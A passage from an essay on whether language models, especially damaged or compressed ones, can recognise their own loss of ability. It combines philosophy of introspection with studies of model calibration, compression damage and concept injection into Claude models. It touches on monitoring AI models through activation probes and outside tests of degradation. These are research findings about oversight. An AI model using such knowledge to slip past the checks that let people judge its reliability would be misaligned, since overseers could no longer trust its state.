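Byrne and Paul reply that George may only have found a way to fake self-knowledge. Even if his knowledge is real, he may have reached it by a backup route, while the rest of us use an inner sense. They compare him to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green". They do this so well that they usually don't learn they have the condition until they take a special test, and nobody discovered it until 1798. In *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, Parrott (2017) also resists Shoemaker's conclusion, arguing that mental states could be distinct from our beliefs about them even if self-blindness is impossible.

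Even if Shoemaker's argument succeeds, a person can still be unaware of a loss, because the argument concerns only knowledge of one's own beliefs. The stroke patient who insisted that she had moved her left arm knew what she believed but was wrong about the arm, as a rational person can be. The argument also applies only to someone of normal intelligence and rationality, so it does not cover a system whose reasoning is damaged too.

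Another of his arguments is more relevant to loss. According to course notes from MIT (2015), he argues that a rational creature removes inconsistencies among its beliefs, and that doing so rationally requires knowing what those beliefs are. A damaged model that got two different totals for the same column of figures might investigate the conflict and discover that its arithmetic was unreliable. The notes include an objection that the corrections could happen automatically, without the creature knowing about them. The reply is that some responses to a conflict, such as running another experiment to settle it, make sense only if the creature knows that its beliefs conflict.

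### Looking at the world instead of the mind

Everyone may answer questions about their beliefs the way George does. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans observed that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider world affairs and not the contents of your mind. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency", meaning that you answer "Do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true.

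Alex Byrne turned this observation into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule works even though many things are true that you don't believe, because you can apply it only once you have taken p to be true, and by then you believe it. Your conclusion that you believe p is correct even if p is false.

A system that reports its beliefs by working out the matter in question can miss a loss of ability. Suppose a damaged model calculates 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408. Asked whether it believes that 17 × 24 is 398, it does the calculation, gets 398 and says yes. The answer correctly reports the model's belief but gives no sign that anything is wrong, because it relies on the damaged arithmetic. An intact model would go through the same steps. Similarly, a woman with a failing memory who is unsure whether she locked the door may try to recall locking it, seem to remember doing so,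 and correctly report that she believes she did.

An inner monitor that detects only beliefs would miss the loss too. Other MIT (2015) course notes quote Shaun Nichols and Steve Stich's proposal for such a mechanism, which copies a belief, puts "I believe that" in front of the copy, and stores the result as a new belief. It would copy the false belief that 17 × 24 is 398 as faithfully as a true one. A system can know very well what it believes and still know nothing about how reliably it forms those beliefs.

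Some failures are noticeable when one considers the world. If the woman tries to recall her neighbour's name and nothing comes, she can tell that she doesn't know it. Failures go unnoticed when the faculty returns a wrong answer that seems right. To catch those, she would have to ask how often similar answers have been correct, now and in the past. That is also a question about the world, and a model could answer it if it had a record of its results and a reliable way to grade them.

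Considering elephants would not tell Gemini anything about its temperature. It had to treat its own sentence as evidence about itself.

### Reading oneself as one reads other people

Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we learn about our own beliefs and decisions by interpreting ourselves, with the same mental faculty we use to interpret other people. We have more evidence in our own case, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. But on his view this evidence still needs interpreting, and we seldom notice we are doing it.

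Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is a classic source of evidence for such views. In one study, they asked shoppers to say which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who took part in experiments gave much the same account of what had influenced their behaviour as observers who had only read or heard a description of the experiments. The participants seemed to be relying on common-sense theories of what influences people, which the observers shared.

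These experiments show that people can be wrong about why they chose something. The shoppers still knew which pair they had chosen, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have much private knowledge about their own sensations and plans. Carruthers's stronger claim, that we have no direct access even to what we believe or have decided, needs further evidence.

Song and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models. Their four models had already judged the temperature of a set of sentences, and the researchers kept those written at the six lowest settings (0 to 0.5) and the six highest (1.5 to 2). They then gave each model every remaining sentence, along with the style and subject requested, and asked whether the writer's temperature was high or low. The models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than guessing in either case.

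Accuracy was low because the models judged by the style the request had called for. Half the sentences in each style came from high temperatures and half from low ones, so judging by style is right about half the time. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, the models relied on a plausible theory, in this case that strange prose means a high temperature. Song and colleagues ran these tests in June 2025, and newer models may infer temperature from text more accurately. But they would probably also be better at judging other models' text, so the improvement wouldn't show that a model has special access to itself.

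If Carruthers is right, a failing system learns of its loss much as an outsider would, by observing bad results and interpreting them correctly. With a mistaken theory, it would identify the wrong cause, as people with Anton syndrome do when they blame poor lighting for their failure to see. Better evidence should help, but interpretation alone does not explain why a stroke patient was convinced that her arm was paralysed by a film of it when seeing it directly had not convinced her.

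### Three definitions for language models

Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection that fits the interpretive view. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. In their successful examples, the temperature setting affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to its report. They count these reports as introspection even though the model had no direct access to the setting. Gemini's account of how it wrote its elephant poem doesn't count, because it was imitative.

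Song and colleagues' results are a problem for the example even under this definition. If a model does no better than chance, its correct answers may be luck rather than an effect of the temperature. However, Comșa and Shanahan tested different, older models and left the question of accuracy to later research.

Their definition would also include a method that could help detect a loss. They suggest that a model could answer the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty, possibly in reasoning the user never sees. If a damaged model does a sum ten times and gets six different totals, it has good evidence that it can't do that sum reliably.

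Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard, with four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because its developers trained it to say so does not meet this criterion.
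3. Internality: the influence of the state on the description runs inside the model, and not through text the model has already produced.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state before or while it reports it.

The temperature guess fails the third criterion. Moving the sentence into hidden reasoning wouldn't help, because the model would still draw its conclusion from words it had sampled.

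Lindsey explains the fourth criterion by imagining that he stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It begins its reply with "I am thinking about", as it would have done anyway, and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The reply is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model had not recognised anything about its state until the word came out. Similarly, damage to a model's weights could happen to make the word "impaired" more likely. If someone then asked the model how it was doing, it would say "I am impaired". This would be true and caused by the damage, but the model would not have recognised the damage before saying so. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice anything unusual, since answering "yes" requires a step beyond repeating the thought. He acknowledges that even this gives only indirect evidence that the fourth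 criterion is met.

Song and colleagues instead define introspection as a process that gives an AI system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. To explain why a causal link isn't enough, they describe an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The fever caused the reading, and the person can correctly report the fever, but few people would call this introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies a similar condition to people, excluding any process that gives knowledge of one's own mind and other minds equally.

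On this definition, the temperature guess fails because anyone can ask for a sentence and judge its style. The method of doing a sum ten times fails for the same reason. A model's access does not have to be perfect. It would count if the model could read some internal state easily, while an outsider needed a laborious analysis of its activations to learn the same thing. Song and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues as evidence that larger models can have such access after extra training to predict their own behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan describe the effect as small and limited to short tasks.

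This standard makes sense for deciding when a model's reports are more useful than an outside test, but it works less well as a definition of awareness of loss. Suppose a damaged model has an internal signal that lets it recognise its damage 80 percent of the time, and its engineers then invent an outside test that uses the same resources and is right 95 percent of the time. Under the standard, the model's access would no longer count as introspection, although the model had not changed and could still use the signal to decide when to use a calculator.

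### Objections to the lightweight account

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that the lightweight account leaves out what makes introspection distinctive. She is arguing against Comșa and Shanahan, and against the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour.

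Zakharova also objects that a language model has no persisting subject whose states it could introspect. Different computers may handle successive replies in a conversation, and the link between them is a written record that the model reads afresh each time. She compares a model's reports about itself to a fictional character's diary, which may be full of introspection even though the character doesn't exist. She accepts that models may have rich internal representations, and that some philosophers would say a subject that exists only for a moment can introspect. Comșa and Shanahan had tried to reduce the problem by asking for the sentence and the judgement in a single reply.

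A lack of continuity would matter more for recognising a loss than for reporting a current state, because a loss involves two times. But even if a compressed model is not the same subject as the original, it could still learn something true and useful about its decline from the original's scores.

Zakharova also objects that a model can be wrong about whose state it is describing. Following Shoemaker, she argues that if you feel hungry, you can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is you or someone else. A model that infers sampling temperature from a text can make this mistake, because another model could have written the text. She compares it to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and later infers from its muddled style that they must have been anxious, an inference they could also make about a stranger's paragraph. She proposes testing whether models judge their own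 output better than other models' output, a comparison Song and colleagues made.

This is a strong objection to the temperature example, and the same confusion could arise when a system loses an ability. A model that finds a page of wrong sums in its context may correctly conclude that something is bad at arithmetic without knowing whether the sums are its own. The objection doesn't apply to reports that depend on an internal signal which can come only from the model itself.

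Her remaining objection is that the lightweight account can't separate introspection from ordinary self-regulation. The human body monitors itself when it sweats or fights an infection, and nobody calls that introspection. She also describes a heating system whose thermostats measure each room's temperature, adjust the heating and send updates to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that rooms don't have mental states, but she argues that the monitoring process could be exactly the same whether it tracks rooms or mental states, so the account would have identified nothing special about introspection. They exclude a scientist who learns about their own mind from brain scans, but she says they never explain which kinds of self-monitoring they would include. *Armstrong's Just-so Story about Consciousness* raises a related worry about accounts of consciousness like Armstrong's,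 since a system could be sensitive to its own states without the person being aware of them.

Zakharova may well be right that "introspection" is too grand a word for this kind of monitoring, but awareness of loss requires less than introspection does. A heating system that detected a failing boiler and switched to a spare would have that awareness.

### What each account would accept as awareness of loss

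The theories of the human mind were not written as tests for machines, so their rows in the table show how we apply them to this question. Here "introspection" means the kind of self-knowledge each theory describes.

| Account | Is the temperature guess introspection? | What would count as awareness of a lost ability |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sense, Armstrong | No, because it is an inference from behaviour | A working internal monitor that detects the failing ability and guides the response to it |
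| Shoemaker | No, because the evidence is open to anyone | No special test, since a loss is not a belief; a rational system could learn of it as it learns other facts |
| Transparency, Evans and Byrne | No, because considering the world does not settle the question | A correct conclusion from a record of past and present results |
| Self-interpretation, Carruthers | Yes, or close to it | A correct interpretation of one's own poor results |
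| Lightweight, Comșa and Shanahan | Yes, if the guess is right because of the setting | An accurate report that the loss caused, even by way of the model's own text |
| Four criteria, Lindsey | No, because the information passes through sampled text | An accurate report that depends on the loss by an internal route, with the loss represented as the model's own state |
| Privileged access, Song and colleagues | No, because outsiders can do it equally well | A report more reliable than any outside test of equal or lower cost |

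The accounts differ most over a compressed model that reads through its own answers, finds eight mistakes in twenty sums and concludes that its arithmetic is poor. This would count as introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but not under Lindsey's or Song and colleagues'. Either way, the warning would help a user decide whether to trust the model's sums.

None of the three definitions for language models requires a comparison with the past. The compressed model from the earlier example used to get 90 of every 100 sums right. It could detect internally, and more reliably than any outsider, that it now gets about 60 right, yet still mistake 60 for its normal level. Armstrong's inner sense has the same limit because it covers only what is happening in the mind now.

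## Whether a failing faculty can register its own failure

A compressed model has no record of its earlier scores, and it may also be unable to tell how well it does now. Checking a sum takes arithmetic, so a system whose arithmetic is failing has to use that same arithmetic to find its mistakes. These two difficulties suggest that a system cannot detect some of its losses from the inside, however carefully engineers design it.

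### The argument and its weakest step

1. To judge how well it exercises an ability, a system must use that ability, or machinery that the ability also uses.
2. Damage to the ability therefore damages the judgement too.
3. To recognise a loss as a loss, the system also needs a baseline.
4. A system that has lost the ability, or has no baseline, therefore cannot tell that it has declined.

The damaged model that calculated 17 × 24 as 398 fits this pattern. If someone asks it to check, it multiplies again with the same damaged weights and confirms the answer, and it has no memory of having calculated 408.

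The argument is weakest where it infers that a system cannot tell it is failing because the failure damages its judgement. A bathroom scale with a worn spring shows the wrong weight, but it still gives heavier people higher readings, so someone who knows this can use it to compare weights. Damaged judgement might likewise be more accurate than guessing, and only experiments can show how accurate it remains. The claim that the system needs a baseline is harder to dispute, because a decline is a change between two times, but what could serve as the baseline is an open question.

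### Whether unskilled people know that they are unskilled

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) made the best-known case that judging how well you do something takes the same ability as doing it. Their example is grammar. Someone who can write a grammatical sentence can also recognise one, and so notice a mistake. People who lack the skill would then have what Kruger and Dunning call a "dual burden", because they make mistakes and also fail to see them.

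In the first of four studies, Kruger and Dunning asked 65 Cornell University students to rate how funny 30 jokes were. They scored the students by how well their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians, then asked them to rank their own ability to recognise what is funny against that of the average Cornell student. The 16 students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low. Across all four studies, which also covered logic and grammar, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average and placed themselves at the 62nd.

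These students had not lost an ability, but if lacking a skill hides the lack, losing the skill might hide the loss.

Critics reply that two ordinary effects could produce most of this pattern. One is regression to the mean: when two measures agree only loosely, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, so a group selected for very low scores will usually rank itself nearer the middle. Kruger and Dunning accepted that this "virtually guarantees" some overestimation. They answered that regression alone should make the top quarter err as much as the bottom quarter, but the top quarter erred less.

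The other effect, a general tendency to think oneself better than average, could explain why the errors at the two ends are unequal. Scientific American reports that, in one comparison, the lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62 percent of the test-takers and the highest scorers thought they had beaten 68 percent. People gave similar estimates whatever their score, so the lowest scorers were the furthest off.

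The figures from the joke study allow a rough check. The students ranked themselves at the 66th percentile on average, and their self-rankings correlated with their scores at only 0.39. The reported test statistic implies that the self-rankings had a standard deviation of about 18 points, whereas percentile ranks have one of about 29. A straight line through such data gives

self-ranking ≈ 66 + 0.39 × (18/29) × (actual rank − 50).

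For an actual rank of 12, the line gives 57, close to the 58 that Kruger and Dunning found. For a rank of 87, it gives 75. The bottom quarter would therefore overestimate their rank by 45 points and the top quarter would underestimate theirs by 12, even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging their own ability.

However, the calculation takes the weak correlation as given, and a correlation of 0.39 already means that students knew rather little about how good they were. The same problem applies to a more sweeping objection from the blog Economics from the Top Down (2022), that the famous chart essentially plots test scores against themselves. The gap would appear even if people ranked themselves at random, but people who did that would have no idea of their own ability. The averages can't show whether low scorers judge themselves less accurately than high scorers do.

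Collecting more averages doesn't settle the cause either. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychological studies, found a similar pattern when people estimated their own IQ. All four quarters put themselves above the 50th percentile, and the lowest performers overestimated by more than the highest underestimated. Clearer Thinking then asks what causes the pattern. A later Cornell chapter, *Dunning Kruger Effect*, also discusses rival explanations: regression, a mixture of noise and bias, and a lack of incentive to answer carefully.

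Tests of particular answers are more informative. Kruger and Dunning cite earlier studies in which students who did poorly on a test were worse at predicting which questions they would get right. In their own grammar study, weak students were also worse at grading other people's work, which a wish to think well of themselves doesn't explain. In their last study, they gave some participants a short lesson in solving the type of logic problem they had just attempted. Those who had done badly rated their earlier performance more accurately after the lesson. Regression doesn't predict that change, although they may simply have learned from the lesson that they had used the wrong method.

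Poor performers are probably somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the 46-point gap in the joke study greatly exaggerates the difference. Kruger and Dunning themselves note that the weakest students had "an inkling" that they were less talented than the best.

### Checking without the lost ability

A check can use a different skill from the task it checks. An old method called casting out nines tests a multiplication by adding up digits until one digit remains. For 17 × 24, the digits of 17 add up to 8 and those of 24 to 6. Multiplying these gives 48, which reduces to 12 and then to 3. The right answer, 408, also reduces to 3, but an answer of 398 would reduce to 20 and then to 2, so it must be wrong.

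A system that had lost long multiplication but kept its times tables could catch most of its errors by casting out nines, which requires only addition and single-digit multiplication. It would miss errors that are multiples of nine, such as writing 480 for 408, and it would have to think of running the check. Still, the case shows that judging an ability does not always require having that ability. Engineers can also build a monitor that shares nothing with the faculty it monitors.

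A system has fewer checks of this kind for recalled facts. Nobody can deduce the capital of Mongolia from other facts, so a system that recalls the wrong city must recognise the error using the same store of knowledge that produced it. But recognising the right answer in a list may be easier than producing it, and a system could use that difference to catch some of its mistakes.

### Two ways for confidence to be good

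One way a system's confidence in its answers can be informative is through calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

Confidence can also rank answers, by being higher for right ones than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the area under the curve, or AUC, named after a graph from which one can calculate it. Its meaning is simple. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and

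AUC = P(the right one has higher confidence) + ½ P(the two are equal).

An AUC of 0.5 means that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one. A model can be well calibrated and have a poor AUC, or the reverse. A model that says "60 percent" every time and is right 60 percent of the time is calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. A model that is 99 percent confident in its right answers and 98 percent confident in its wrong ones has an AUC of 1, but it is badly overconfident when it is wrong.

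Suppose damage lowers a model's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent and its mean confidence from 88 to 80 percent. For simplicity, assume the model outputs only two levels of confidence.

| Out of 100 sums | Intact | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| At 90% confidence | 86 right, 4 wrong | 40 right, 10 wrong |
| At 70% confidence | 4 right, 6 wrong | 20 right, 30 wrong |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 88% | 80% |
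| AUC | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The damaged model is overconfident by 20 points, but its confidence still ranks its answers nearly as well as before. If it sends the 50 sums it is least confident about to a calculator, it gets 90 out of 100 right, compared with 80 if it sends 50 at random. Its confidence therefore remains useful, even though the model does not detect the damage.

### What can serve as a baseline

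In the example, a mean confidence of 80 is evidence of a decline only when compared with the earlier mean of 88 on sums of the same difficulty. On its own, the 80 could mean that the model has always averaged 80 or that someone gave it harder sums.

With ten sums, the evidence of damage is strong. The intact model reports low confidence on about one sum in ten, and the damaged model on five in ten. An intact model would report low confidence on five or more sums in a batch of ten only about once in 600 batches. But the damaged model would still underestimate its decline. If it took its confidence at face value, it would conclude that it now gets 80 sums right, when it gets 60.

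The baseline doesn't have to be a memory. Before the damage, an engineer might set an alarm to go off when the model has low confidence in its answers to more than three sums in ten. That threshold reflects how the intact model performed, even though the rule doesn't refer to past performance. Published scores in the model's training data or the typical scores of similar systems could also serve as a baseline, though comparison with similar systems can show only that a system is worse than others of its kind, not that it has declined.

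A baseline is useless, though, if the system mistakes it for a current measurement, as seems to happen in dementia when a person's self-image is out of date. The system needs an old measurement, a new one, and some way to tell which is which.

### What eight damaged language models lost, and in what order

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, studied how damage affects both the abilities of language models and the outward signs of their loss. They damaged eight models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in up to seven ways each: adding random noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random units, removing random layers, pruning with Wanda, pruning with SparseGPT, and quantizing with GPTQ. They applied each method at several strengths, producing more than 1,100 damaged conditions in total.

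Each damaged model attempted 16 tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and answering science questions. It had to answer in four formats: choosing from a list, writing only the answer, writing it inside a small machine-readable template, and writing it twice with a comma in between.

To compare tasks fairly, Wang and Bagci subtracted the score that guessing would give. If a is accuracy and κ is chance, the share of the ability that remains is

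c = (a after damage − κ) / (a before damage − κ).

On a question with four options, guessing alone gives 25 percent, so a fall in accuracy from 85 to 55 percent leaves half of the ability. The fraction left, c, was then fitted as c ≈ exp(−n × h), where h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of a particular task in a particular format.

The tasks failed in nearly the same order whatever the damage. Within a model, the order under one kind of random damage correlated with the order under another at a median of 0.90, and the orders under pruning and quantization correlated with the random ones at 0.875. Three properties of a question predicted how early it would fail:

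- **How securely the intact model held the answer.** Tasks failed earlier when the model had given the right answer only a small lead over its closest rival. Capitals of well-known countries had large leads and lasted longest, while each extra number to add made arithmetic more fragile.
- **How familiar the answer was.** Facts whose answers are rare in a large collection of training text disappeared before common ones.
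- **How much the model had to write.** Choosing from a list survived best. The median fragility under random damage was 1.5 times higher for the bare answer, 2.5 times for the template and 8 times for writing the answer twice.

At these ratios, damage that leaves 80 percent of the ability to choose from a list would leave about 72 percent of the ability to write the bare answer, but only 17 percent of the ability to write it twice.

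A similar pattern occurs in semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things. Patients lose less familiar knowledge first, and they lose the ability to name an object before the ability to pick it out. Their wrong answers also tend to be familiar ones. When a damaged model gave the wrong capital from the test, that city was more common than the correct one in 62 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Wang and Bagci say the likeness is in what disappears and in what order, and doesn't show a shared mechanism.

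Self-detection is harder when a model substitutes a familiar city for an obscure one, because the answer still looks like a plausible capital. But choosing from a list is more robust than writing an answer, so the model might be able to check what it wrote by seeing whether it would choose the same answer from several candidates. A disagreement would suggest an error. Wang and Bagci didn't test this check.

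### Few outward signs of the damage

When the damaged models wrote bare answers, their errors were fluent, and only 0.2 percent of them broke the requested format. The models' confidence, which Wang and Bagci measured as the probability of the top candidate in a list, also fell more slowly than their accuracy. Wang and Bagci label the confidence result exploratory because they had not preregistered a prediction about it.

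Wang and Bagci's account of why tasks fail suggests why this might happen. Damage randomly raises or lowers the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, measured as a difference in log-probability, and the model still answers correctly as long as the lead stays above zero. In a choice between two answers, a lead of 2 makes the right answer about 7.4 times as probable as its rival, which is 88 percent confidence. If damage shifts the lead by −3.4, to −1.4, the rival becomes about four times as probable as the right answer, and the model gives the wrong answer with 80 percent confidence. A large shift can therefore produce a confident mistake as easily as a hesitant one. They use the account to explain which tasks are fragile, so extending it to confidence is a guess.

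They also ran a preregistered test of whether an observer could estimate the loss without knowing the correct answers. They tried three such "label-free" signals, fitted the relation between each signal and the loss on seven models, and used it to predict the loss in the eighth. The score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. A negative value means the predictions did worse than giving the average loss every time.

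| Signal | What it needs from the intact model | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A rise in failures to keep to the format when writing the answer twice | Its earlier failure rate | 0.383 |
| A rise in how improbable the model finds a fixed passage of text | Its earlier result on that passage | −0.880 |
| The difference between the two models' next-token probabilities on that passage | The intact model itself, or its stored probabilities | −0.153 |

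None of the signals reached 0.5, the target Wang and Bagci had set in advance for the best one. The failure is more striking because every signal came with a baseline. An observer could see that the model had changed without knowing how much it had degraded.

Models can look badly damaged while their knowledge is largely intact. At intermediate damage, 83 percent of the errors in the write-it-twice format were visible failures to follow the format, but 79 percent of those replies still contained the correct answer. Models can also give neat, fluent answers that are wrong.

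Wang and Bagci conclude that detecting degradation in a model already in use requires tests with known answers or human oversight. That is sensible practical advice, but their results don't show that a damaged model has no usable information about its own state. They looked for a rule that would carry over from one model to another, but a signal might still work within a single model whose history is known. They also did not include confidence among the three signals, look for signs of damage in the activations, or ask the models whether anything was wrong.

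Because the order of failure was so regular, Wang and Bagci could measure a compressed model on four tasks and predict its accuracy on the other twelve with a median error of 11 to 12 percentage points. Assuming that every ability declined equally gave errors of 20 to 21 points. Fragility figures from other model families worked almost as well as the model's own. A damaged model given its results on a few tasks with known answers, along with the intact model's scores, could in principle infer much of the rest of its loss.

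The pattern has limits. Under GPTQ, each model's order agreed with its own order under random damage, but the orders hardly agreed between models (median correlation 0.095). The pattern also failed on longer tasks, such as writing code or reasoning in steps. Only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place between two kinds of damage, too few to meet the preregistered standard. The results apply only to short answers in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

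### What undamaged models know about their own abilities

A damaged model is unlikely to assess itself better than it did before the damage, so how well healthy models assess themselves sets a rough upper limit. Research on whether language models can predict their own successes largely goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022).

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three companies to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming problems before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, but most could tell to some extent which problems they would solve (AUC above 0.5). More capable models weren't generally better at this, although successive Claude models from Anthropic did improve.

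In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested how models use a record of their own results. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for a correct solution and costing a dollar for a wrong one. The model could see its earlier decisions and their outcomes, and could turn any contract down. The researchers chose problems so that a model could solve half of them on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing.

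After several contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half and was making a profit, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned about nothing. Sonnet made money mainly by becoming more cautious. Its ability to tell which problems it could solve, measured by AUC, didn't improve. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, even though it was failing half the time.

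A record of failures can partly correct a model's general level of confidence without helping it identify which answers are wrong. For a damaged model, that would be enough to justify more caution. But the model could not learn from the record which abilities it had lost unless the record listed results by ability.

In the third experiment, models worked through long software repairs and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work went on, slowly gaining confidence even on tasks they would eventually fail. Models trained to reason at length did no better than others. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, so current models may well do better.

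A percentage stated by a model may not reflect anything inside it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided asking for one by having models play a game in which they could answer each question themselves or pass it to a teammate. The goal was for the team to get as many right as possible. A model with useful information about its own knowledge should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

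Many of the models could tell which questions they would get right, but only weakly. Ackerman controlled for features that might make a question look hard, such as its length and topic. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had got the question right in an earlier test never exceeded 0.3. When he measured uncertainty by the spread of the model's probabilities over the possible answers, the best correlation was nearly 0.5. Only one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, did well enough for its team to beat the better team member playing alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets.

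Models often relied on how hard a question looked, and they misread some of the cues. Several declined more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Relying on apparent difficulty would make it much harder for a model to detect a loss, because a question about an obscure date looks equally hard before and after the damage. The model may decline the same questions at 60 percent accuracy as it did at 90.

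Ackerman also tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. He showed a model a question from an earlier test, told it that its previous answer had been wrong without revealing that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said. Some models changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to answer again, but at best only about half as much as they should have. Even a model that did this perfectly couldn't use it to recover a lost baseline after damage, because it would reconstruct the answers of its damaged self.

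Models' activations hold more information about coming failures than the models seem to use. Barkan and colleagues cite work that uses a model's activations on a question to predict whether it will answer correctly, before it has written any of the answer. Researchers have also trained small add-on networks, with a few million weights, to read a model's internal activity and flag answers that are likely to be wrong, sometimes before the answer is complete.

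However, engineers train such a predictor on answers already known to be right or wrong, and it is separate from the process the model uses to answer. Its success shows that the model's activations contain information about whether an answer is right, but not that the model has its own way of reading that information. A predictor trained only on healthy models may also become unreliable if damage shifts the activations far from those it was trained on.

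### How much of the conclusion survives

A failing faculty can sometimes detect its own failure. Many real systems have a check that does not depend on the lost ability, and after partial damage a system's confidence may still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system would need outside help to find its mistakes if all its checks depended on the lost ability and its confidence no longer tended to be higher for right answers at all.

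The argument that a system needs a baseline to recognise its own decline still holds almost entirely, but it has little to do with failing faculties. A healthy system without a baseline couldn't recognise an improvement either. A missing baseline is also the easier problem to fix, since an engineer can put the old scores in the model's context.

A weaker but more useful version of the claim about damaged judgement is that a system relying on its own confidence will tend to underestimate how much it has lost, because its confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy. Wang and Bagci's exploratory result supports this for language models, and the overconfidence of healthy models makes it more plausible. The weaker claim leaves open whether a model could do better by using some other internal sign of the damage that doesn't depend on judging its answers.

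## Language models reporting disturbances in their activations

If a model could detect that its activations were unusual, it would have a sign of trouble that didn't depend on judging its own answers. Researchers test for this by deliberately disturbing the activations, so they know exactly what changed and when. In concept injection, they add the activation pattern of a known concept, such as bread, to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual.

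### How concept injection works

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, injected concepts into nine of the company's Claude models. For a word such as "bread", the procedure went like this:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, on the token just before its reply.
2. Do the same with many other words and take the average.
3. Subtract the average from the activations for bread. The result is a vector v, a list of numbers that captures what is particular to bread.
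4. In a new conversation, add the vector to the activations h at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α, so that h′ = h + αv.

This example uses three numbers, though an actual vector has thousands. If the activations for "bread" are (2, 5, 1) and the average is (2, 3, 2), subtracting the average gives the vector (0, 2, −1). Adding the vector at a strength of 2 means doubling it first, so activations of (1, 1, 4) become (1, 5, 2).

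In the new conversation, the researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and lasts through the reply.

A model might say "yes" simply because the question invites it, so trials without an injection are needed, just as a compressed model needs to be compared with the uncompressed original. The injection could also make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

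### What the Claude models reported

A reply counted as a success only if the model wrote coherently, said that it noticed an injected thought, and named the right concept or something close to it. The model also had to report the thought before using the word for the concept, since otherwise it could have learned about the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey tested no Claude model newer than Opus 4.1, and the later studies used open models, whose activations outsiders can alter.

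The best models failed in most trials. When the injection was weak, they usually denied noticing anything. In one case, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it began to deny an injection, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of the sentence, and changed its answer. The injected concept affected the output in both cases, but the model noticed only in the second, and only from the text it had written.

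The model most often reported vectors representing abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100.

The model also did much worse if nobody had told it about injections. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised what was happening. A model with a real fault would usually be in this position, because nobody would have warned it.

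### Words put into the model's mouth

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researcher gives the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but then writes the model's reply for it, for instance "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident, Claude Opus 4.1 normally replies that it was an accident.

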